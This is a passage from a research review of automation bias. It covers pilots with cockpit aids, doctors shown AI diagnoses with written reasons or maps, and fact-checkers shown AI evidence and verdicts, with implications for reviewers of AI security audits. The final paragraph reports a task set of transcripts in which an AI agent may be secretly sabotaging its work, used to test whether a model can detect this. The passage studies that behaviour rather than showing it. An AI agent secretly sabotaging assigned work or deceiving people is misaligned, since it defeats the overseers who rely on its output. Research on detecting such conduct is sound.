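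Suggested patches reduce this work only a little. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Wheeler explains in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that AI-written patches for complex flaws often fail.

The effect of the written justification is hard to isolate in these records because it arrives with the location of the bug, the proof of concept and sometimes the patch. It also affects maintainers differently from the phishing analysts in Bono's trial, who often accepted a wrong verdict. Stenberg records errors that his team eventually caught, so they show time lost. Any false reports that curl accepted would be counted in its figures as confirmed vulnerabilities.

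Valsorda concludes that maintainers no longer owe strangers' reports special attention, because they can run the same models themselves and an outsider they don't already trust can't meaningfully help them decide which findings are real. On this view, a well-argued report from an unknown sender deserves about as much confidence as the model's raw output.

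## Pilots and automated warnings in flight simulators

In a flight simulator, researchers decide in advance when an automated aid will be wrong, so they can count every mistake that follows, while the curl maintainers can count only the errors they eventually notice. Researchers can also compare people who have the aid with people who don't. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used simulators in work for NASA to study what they called automation bias. Their aids displayed short messages without reasons, so the results show how people respond to a verdict that comes with no justification.

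### A monitoring aid with planted failures

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Each student completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If three gauges went red together, they were supposed to press a separate reset button.

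Half the students had an Automated Monitoring Aid, which announced these events on the screen and stated which button to press. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. For example, it might tell the student to press the button for one gauge when all three were red. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The other half had only the gauges and map.

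| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students working alone. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. (Skitka doesn't give the unaided students' score on those six events. The figure of about 6 is what remains of their total after subtracting the other two rows.)

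Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as an alarming sign for modern cockpit design, but the students with the aid did better overall. The aid raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the 88 ordinary events and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 failures. By the net-effect formula, the aid would have lowered overall accuracy if it had been right less than about 80% of the time, assuming students responded to it in the same way. That calculation counts every event equally, whereas an airline would give some events more weight than others.

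Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits who flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.

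### Why people followed the aid against accurate gauges

The students who followed wrong instructions had the correct reading on the same screen. They may not have looked at it, or they may have looked and trusted the aid more. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios that showed the student both readings.

In one scenario, an aircraft's computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this problem. The versions varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also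 produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice because they fail to check it, not because they give contrary evidence too little weight.

The conclusion is plausible, but students answered the scenarios without a joystick, time pressure or any need to look around for information. The answers show that students can weigh two sources sensibly when told how reliable each one is, although they don't establish what students did in the simulator, where Skitka measured button presses and not eye movements.

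The scenarios suggested another reason for following wrong instructions. When only one source recommended action, students tended to follow that source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. At the imaginary power plant, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the flight task, wrong instructions were typically to press a button when the gauges showed that no action was needed, so some of the apparent deference to the aid may have been a preference for acting. The same preference could lead a code reviewer to order an unnecessary fix. But it can't explain why Bono's phishing analysts missed more attacks after false all-clears, which recommended no action.

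Parasuraman and Manzey explain both omission and commission errors in terms of attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the raw information as an aid proves reliable. This usually does no harm, so nothing corrects the habit until the aid fails. On their account, a person can even look at a gauge reading that contradicts the aid without taking it in.

People may not realize that their check was incomplete. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" signals that had not been present but that they would have expected to see. If the same happens in audits, asking reviewers whether they checked the code would be a poor way to find out whether they did.

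### Warnings, training, crews and accountability

Skitka warned every student who used the aid that it could fail, but they still made many errors. Because all of them were warned, the experiment can't show how many errors the warning prevented. The students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

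A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies at once. Some students flew alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Skitka also varied what students learned beforehand:

- One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. They followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions.
- Another group learned that they must check every instruction. They followed 3.31.
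- A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59.

Only the third kind of training significantly reduced commission errors, from 64% of the wrong instructions to 43%. Neither the "Verify" label nor a second crew member had a significant effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Training people to question instructions may do little to prevent omissions, because there is no instruction to question and the person has to keep searching without a prompt.

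A second reviewer may still be useful despite the result for pairs. Skitka gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to work on while watching the instruments, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Two people with competing work may both leave the monitoring to the aid. A related NASA study found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

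When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, the pilots did not make significantly fewer errors. But pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in an analysis after the experiment, however, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A company can't assume that putting a reviewer's name on each decision will make the reviewer feel accountable in the same way.

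### An icing aid that showed its confidence

Later experiments on aircraft icing changed what the aid displayed. Ice can make an aircraft stall, meaning that its wings no longer produce enough lift. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots with an aid that either described the icing condition or told them how to respond. Accurate information of either kind helped, but pilots did worse with inaccurate information than with no aid, particularly when it came as a command.

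McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether pilots would use such an aid better if they knew its confidence at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its assessment.

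Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work. The last result matters most for catching errors because it shows pilots abandoning a mistaken course of action.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out that the display also had a drawback. Many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots reported that they always rejected the aid's advice when its confidence was low. This protected them from the aid's errors, but it also led to underreliance because some of the rejected advice was right.

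A confidence display is the closest thing to a justification in these cockpit experiments, but it can warn the pilot to be more careful about the present case, even when this weakens the case for the aid's advice. An AI's written justification normally supports its verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong. However, the justification for line 42 of the online shop shows the reviewer where to look, while a statement that the AI is 60% confident gives her nothing in the code to test. A confidence figure is also useful only if advice marked 60% is right about 60% of the time, and confident wording in a justification is not guaranteed to match accuracy in this way.

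### Reasons and confidence tested separately

Tatasciore and colleagues tested the two kinds of information in one experiment, although the participants were students and the task was not set in a cockpit. The 131 participants had up to 25 seconds on each of 200 missions to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to consider travel time, fuel use, how easily an enemy might spot each vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

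For half the missions, participants saw only how important the aid rated each consideration. For the other half, they also saw a table and graphs showing which conditions the aid had counted and how it had calculated each score. When the aid was wrong, the mistake was visible there, such as a missing symbol for rain or a miscalculation of the rain's effect. The display therefore accurately showed the aid's calculation, whereas an AI-written justification may not reflect how the AI reached its conclusion.

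Showing the reasoning raised acceptance of correct advice from about 86% to 91%. Participants rejected wrong advice about as often as before (73%, compared with 72%), even though they could now see the error. They also reached correct decisions about a second faster and trusted the aid more. Overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because participants rejected good advice less often. They had been right about 83% of the time in practice missions without advice, so the recommendation seems to have added little without the reasoning.

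The reasoning seems to have helped people confirm sound calculations but not notice faulty ones, which a reviewer also needs to do. Kaufman and Murali's programmers similarly recognized correct assertions more often than incorrect ones. The reasoning did not merely persuade people, since they accepted no more wrong advice than before. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a worse result, in which more information about an aid's reasoning made people less likely to reject its wrong advice.

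About half the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but they made no overall difference to performance. When the aid was somewhat confident, people rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations and accepted 87% of its right ones. When it was highly confident, they rejected 64% of the wrong ones and accepted 91% of the right ones. The labels made people more cautious on some missions and less cautious on others, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

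The pilots in the icing task may have benefited more because they could see how the aircraft responded and adjust their actions. Participants in the vehicle task learned whether they were right only after making a final choice. A reviewer who closes a security warning also decides before getting feedback, and she may never learn that she was wrong.

### From the cockpit to the audit

The attentional account fits an audit in which the AI is right about most files. A reviewer with a long queue has other work competing for her attention, and each correct verdict gives her a little less reason to open the next file, so she may have stopped looking for serious flaws by the time the AI misses one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both the aviation findings and signs of automation bias in people who work with AI, including in medical diagnosis. It also describes a randomized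 experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI when correcting them took extra effort.

Checking took almost no effort in Skitka's flight task, since students could spot a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was always right. Their errors count against the prediction by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people will catch mistakes if checking is easy enough, although students earning course credit had little to lose by being wrong. An auditor rarely has a check this quick and reliable, especially for a claim that no vulnerability exists.

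Auditors also usually work under less time pressure. A gauge event in the flight task lasted ten seconds, and the student had to keep steering throughout. An auditor can usually spend minutes or hours on a finding, return to it later or ask a colleague, so the simulator's error rates can't be used to estimate an auditor's. Skitka's aid also gave a command without giving a reason. A student who ignored the gauges knew, if she thought about it, that she had seen no evidence, but a reviewer who has read three sentences about the path from a web request to line 42 may feel that she has already examined the code.

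## Doctors shown AI diagnoses with explanations

Written reasons can make doctors more likely to accept an AI's diagnosis even when it is wrong. Medical researchers have tested this more directly than security researchers have, because they can give professionals cases with known answers and change only what accompanies the AI's diagnosis. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with chest X-rays, in which doctors preferred written reasons to every other format but handled wrong advice worse with them than with a picture. In trials of newer language models, wrong diagnoses also did considerable harm, but for most of these trials we can't tell how much the accompanying text contributed.

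### Explanations in the form of pictures

When a medical AI reads images, researchers usually explain its diagnoses with pictures, most commonly saliency maps, which color the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Regulators called for explanations partly because they hoped doctors would use them to catch the AI's mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions and explanations affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned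 some clinicians to see image explanations as well.

| Change from 73.0%, in points | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

An explanation that reveals an AI's error helps only if the reader looks at the error and understands why it matters. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations revealed the model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they restored only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference that chance could explain. Similarly, students choosing between uncrewed vehicles in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from seeing the aid's faulty calculation.

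The type of visual explanation also affects accuracy, at least when the AI is right. In 2022, a study had 220 American physicians each judge eight chest X-rays, six with correct AI advice and two with incorrect advice. The advice came with either a box marking the region of the X-ray that supported it or a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. With correct advice, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the comparison. With incorrect advice, the rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. Everyone saw some explanation, so these figures don't show whether either kind is better than none.

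Reviews of this research find no consistent benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Sometimes nearly all the benefit comes from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an added image explanation.

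### Written reasons for chest X-ray findings

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, separated the written reason from the verdict, which Bono's phishing trial could not do. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of them not specialists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- the AI's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, with no explanation;
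- the finding with a saliency map;
- the finding with a written reason;
- the finding with both.

The participant then decided whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right about 70% of the time. The researchers presented each condition as a different AI, so that participants' opinion of one would not carry over to the next.

The AI's explanations read like sentences from hospital X-ray reports because the researchers had trained it on such reports. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, separately from whether the finding was right, so a wrong finding could still have a highly rated explanation. This happened in one case where the AI wrongly suggested alveolar hemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs).

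Average accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the AI's right findings from its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants with a written reason were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was in the better half for factual quality, participants agreed with it 10.1 points more often with a written reason than with no explanation.

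When the AI was right but its explanation was in the worse half, participants were also 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map, because poor text was less likely than a poor map to make them reject correct advice. The persuasion hypothesis predicts this pattern. Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when shown text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions, and the extra agreement helped or hurt depending on whether the AI was right.

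The evidence that text explanations are worse than none is narrower than the paper's phrase "severe overreliance" suggests. It comes from cases where the AI's finding was wrong but its explanation was factually better, and the paper reports several of the p-values only as below .05. The model was also small and built for X-rays. A current language model would write longer and more fluent explanations, which might persuade more people or give them more to check.

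Participants' opinions did not reflect how the explanations affected them. They preferred the AI that gave written reasons and ranked the one with maps last. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all four equally accurate. They spent longer on each X-ray with text (42.8 seconds, compared with 36.0 with no explanation), but the extra time did not make them better at catching errors.

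Combining text and map worked best when good explanations accompanied right findings and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate with both than with text alone. Perhaps the map showed them where on the X-ray to check the text, as the links in SAFE's explanations lead a programmer to the code. When good explanations accompanied wrong findings and poor explanations accompanied right ones, the combination seemed to lower accuracy slightly compared with no explanation (p = .06).

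### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A larger trial with specialists reached a more favorable conclusion about written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different type of uncorrected GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

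| Output | AI right (of 20 cases) | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 (p = .150) |
| Ranked list (top diagnosis) | 13 | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 (p = .446) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 (p = .001) |

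The ranges show how often radiologists followed the AI when its explanation was correct and when it was not. Whether the diagnosis was correct mattered much more than whether the explanation was.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little more than the diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have benefited them by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses rather than by helping them catch wrong ones.

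The reasoning group also had better advice. Its 7.2-point lead over the group with little or no explanation is partly due to GPT-4 diagnosing one more of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, which can move average accuracy by up to 5 points. The lead was still significant (p = .016) in a statistical model that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the briefer output, and the difference was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

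The ranked list had the worst result, although doctors often use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. Tufano and colleagues suspected the same narrowing in code review. However, the list's top diagnosis was wrong in more cases than the other outputs were, and radiologists may have made the same mistakes in those cases without the AI.

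### Planted errors and physicians trained in using AI

Training in the use of AI does not prevent these mistakes, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

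Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

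These averages include the three cases that both groups saw without errors. If the groups did equally well on those, first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 62% with planted errors, nearly 29 points lower than without them. Using the AI was optional, and only about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The drop among physicians who read the flawed recommendations may therefore have been larger.

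The participants had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste is less likely to explain this result than the errors in Skitka's flight simulator. The result doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Training did prevent some errors among Skitka's students.

The Pakistani trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI, so part of the gap comes from losing good help rather than from harm by bad help. Clinicians can still do worse with wrong advice than with none, as they did with Jabbour's biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations had the same effect. The trial also had no group that received the wrong diagnoses without the rest of ChatGPT's recommendation, so the effect of the prose remains unknown.

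Doctors can also miss errors in AI-written text before sending it to a patient. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct them adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The physicians were checking the replies themselves, as a code reviewer checks an AI's comments before passing them on, so the simulation didn't test AI-written justifications.

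### Real sources attached to wrong answers

One proposed remedy is to make the AI cite sources, so that doctors can check its answer against something it did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use such citations. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the AI's choice with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported that choice before keeping or changing their first answer. The model, Llama-4 Scout, gave only its choice, so the physicians read no AI-written argument.

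Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both.

| | Physician judged at least one passage supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
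| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it, but those who thought a passage supported it gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing what makes the answer correct. Similarly, an AI that wrongly judges the online shop secure could cite the helper, even though the second page never calls it.

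The experiment doesn't establish that the citations caused the switches. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the passages, and physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The result for wrong answers also rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers call for experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, and no passages. No group saw the passages without the AI's answer, an arrangement other researchers have tried with fact-checkers.

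Trusting a supportive passage was reasonable on average. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Of the 219 disagreements in the table, the AI was right in 171 (78%). Physicians who leaned toward the AI therefore gained more right answers than they lost, but they also made some mistakes they would not have made alone.

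Tufano and colleagues recommend that code reviewers finish their own review before reading the AI's. Chanda's physicians gave their own answers first, and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the AI disagreed. A first answer at least makes such reversals visible, so an organization could ask for a second opinion whenever a reviewer changes a verdict after reading the AI's.

### Experienced readers resist wrong advice better

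Expertise protects doctors from wrong advice, but only partly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. It was always right on the first ten, to build up its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

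| Readers' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI was right, so a manager could not have told from results on ordinary cases which reviewers would catch the AI's errors. The manager would learn more by planting a few known errors in the queue. Even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, although some of those cases may have been difficult without it.

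Experience did not help Kaufman and Murali's programmers judge AI-written assertions. Perhaps experience helps most when it lets a person recognize the answer on sight, as a radiologist may with a mammogram, and less when each case requires new reasoning. Doctors also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping*. If auditors do the same, even experienced ones may accept an AI's mistaken all-clear for unfamiliar code.

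### How a misleading aid can still find more cancers

AI has improved breast cancer screening overall, even though its errors mislead the people who read the mammograms. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 on a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a separate eye-tracking experiment. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias would predict.

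Both results are possible because the AI flags many more cancers than it misses. Suppose that readers alone find 71 of 100 cancers, and that an AI flags 90 of the 100. If readers confirm 90% of the flagged cancers, they find 81. They also find about four of the ten that the AI missed, compared with about seven if they worked alone. Their total is 85, because with the AI they find 17 more of the cancers it flagged and three fewer of those it missed. By the net-effect formula, readers would do better without the AI only if it flagged less than about 63% of cancers. The 90% figures are invented, but the balance would be similar for any aid that is usually right.

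The Swedish trial compared two ways of running a screening program and did not test explanations. Its overall detection rates also don't show how radiologists handled the cancers that the AI missed. Screening programs can accept missing some cancers if they find many more in total, and tumors don't adapt to the AI's weaknesses. A security team has less reason to rely on the average, because one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker who is looking for it.

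## Fact-checkers shown evidence, reasoning or a verdict

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment always saw passages from medical guidelines next to the AI's answer, so the experiment couldn't show what such passages do by themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts, tested this by showing different groups different parts of one AI assistant's output. Quoted evidence alone improved people's accuracy. When the AI's reasoning and verdict came with the evidence, people did worse than unaided on the cases the AI got wrong.

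### How the assistant worked

Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. The participants were online workers from a pool screened for general competence, not for skill at checking facts.

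The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written examples of fact-checking. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected quotes from the search results, and a program checked that they were word for word.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotes.
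5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The AI chose the quotes from other people's words. It produced the explanation and the verdict itself, and together these correspond to what a security tool attaches to a finding.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

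The AI's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. Participants working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time, so having people decide every case would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = .012). The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

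This kind of routing also misses many of the AI's errors. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and that about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that no person would have checked.

### Ten versions of the same help

Jain and colleagues then tested which kind of help improved people's judgments of the 280 uncertain sentences. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72:

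- One group had no help.
- One saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotes.
- Six saw different combinations of the quotes with reasoning, the verdict and the AI's confidence.
- One saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

Everyone with an assistant read warnings that it could be misleading.

Participants without help judged 67.3% of the sentences correctly. (A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which fits the figures below.) Accuracy rose to 73.3% with search results and quotes (p = .023). No other form of help made a significant difference. The table separates the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for groups that never saw the verdict.

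| What participants saw | Correct, all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper reports that this group did significantly worse than unaided participants when the AI was wrong (p < .001). Also showing the AI's confidence didn't prevent this.

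A verdict shown alone helped people when it was right. When it was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by an amount that chance could explain. When a wrong verdict came with quotes and reasoning, the estimated drop was more than twice as large in log-odds, the scale of the study's statistical model. Quotes alone did no measurable harm, and neither did a display with reasoning but no verdict. The harm seems to come from combining a verdict with an argument that supports it, although Jain and colleagues don't report a direct test of the verdict alone against the verdict with quotes and reasoning.

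The benefit of evidence is less certain because it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and its p-value of .023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine tests. Accuracy with evidence was significantly higher than with either a verdict and confidence score or two opposing arguments, but not significantly higher than with the other forms of help.

### Why the best form depends on the AI's accuracy

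By the net-effect formula, the version with reasoning and verdicts gained 14.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong. Evidence alone gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost none when it was wrong. Evidence alone therefore led to more correct decisions on the uncertain sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, the persuasive version, which shows reasoning and verdicts, would outperform the evidence version once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A company that tested both versions on all its cases could therefore choose the persuasive one, then use it on the uncertain cases where it works worse. Jain and colleagues recommend testing assistance on the cases people will actually receive.

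### Practice removed the benefit

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without help, these workers judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

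This result also weakens the study's headline figure. When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of people who saw evidence, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using unaided people. But the unaided answers came from the first wave, when workers had less practice, while the answers with evidence were collected between the two waves. In the last wave, the same method reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% with unaided people, so much of the earlier two-point difference may have been due to practice.

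Professional auditors presumably resemble the practiced workers more, so the harm from the full output may be more relevant to them than the benefit of the quotes.

### Two suggested answers across many tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a larger project directed by Jain, extended the work to other tasks but had no group that saw only evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 questions about science, facts, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. When its confidence was low, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

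On 122 such questions, these participants were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone. About two thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = .006). On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that chance could explain (p = .213).

Participants adopted the AI's suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people who saw the suggestions did no worse than people without them. The suggestions didn't clearly help on these questions either, a milder problem than the harm in the fact-checking study. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion, even though the second was sometimes correct.

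Routing by confidence worked much less well here, raising overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The majority of people answered correctly where the AI did not on only 85 of the 952 test questions. The best routing rule sent only nine of those 85 to people, because the AI was usually confident about the others.

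The deception transcripts are the closest to security work, and on these the AI's confidence scores were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set, the question was whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its assigned work. GPT-5-mini judged 57.8% of these transcripts correctly. Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the human majority would have reached 79.7%, but the confidence scores didn't help with that choice.

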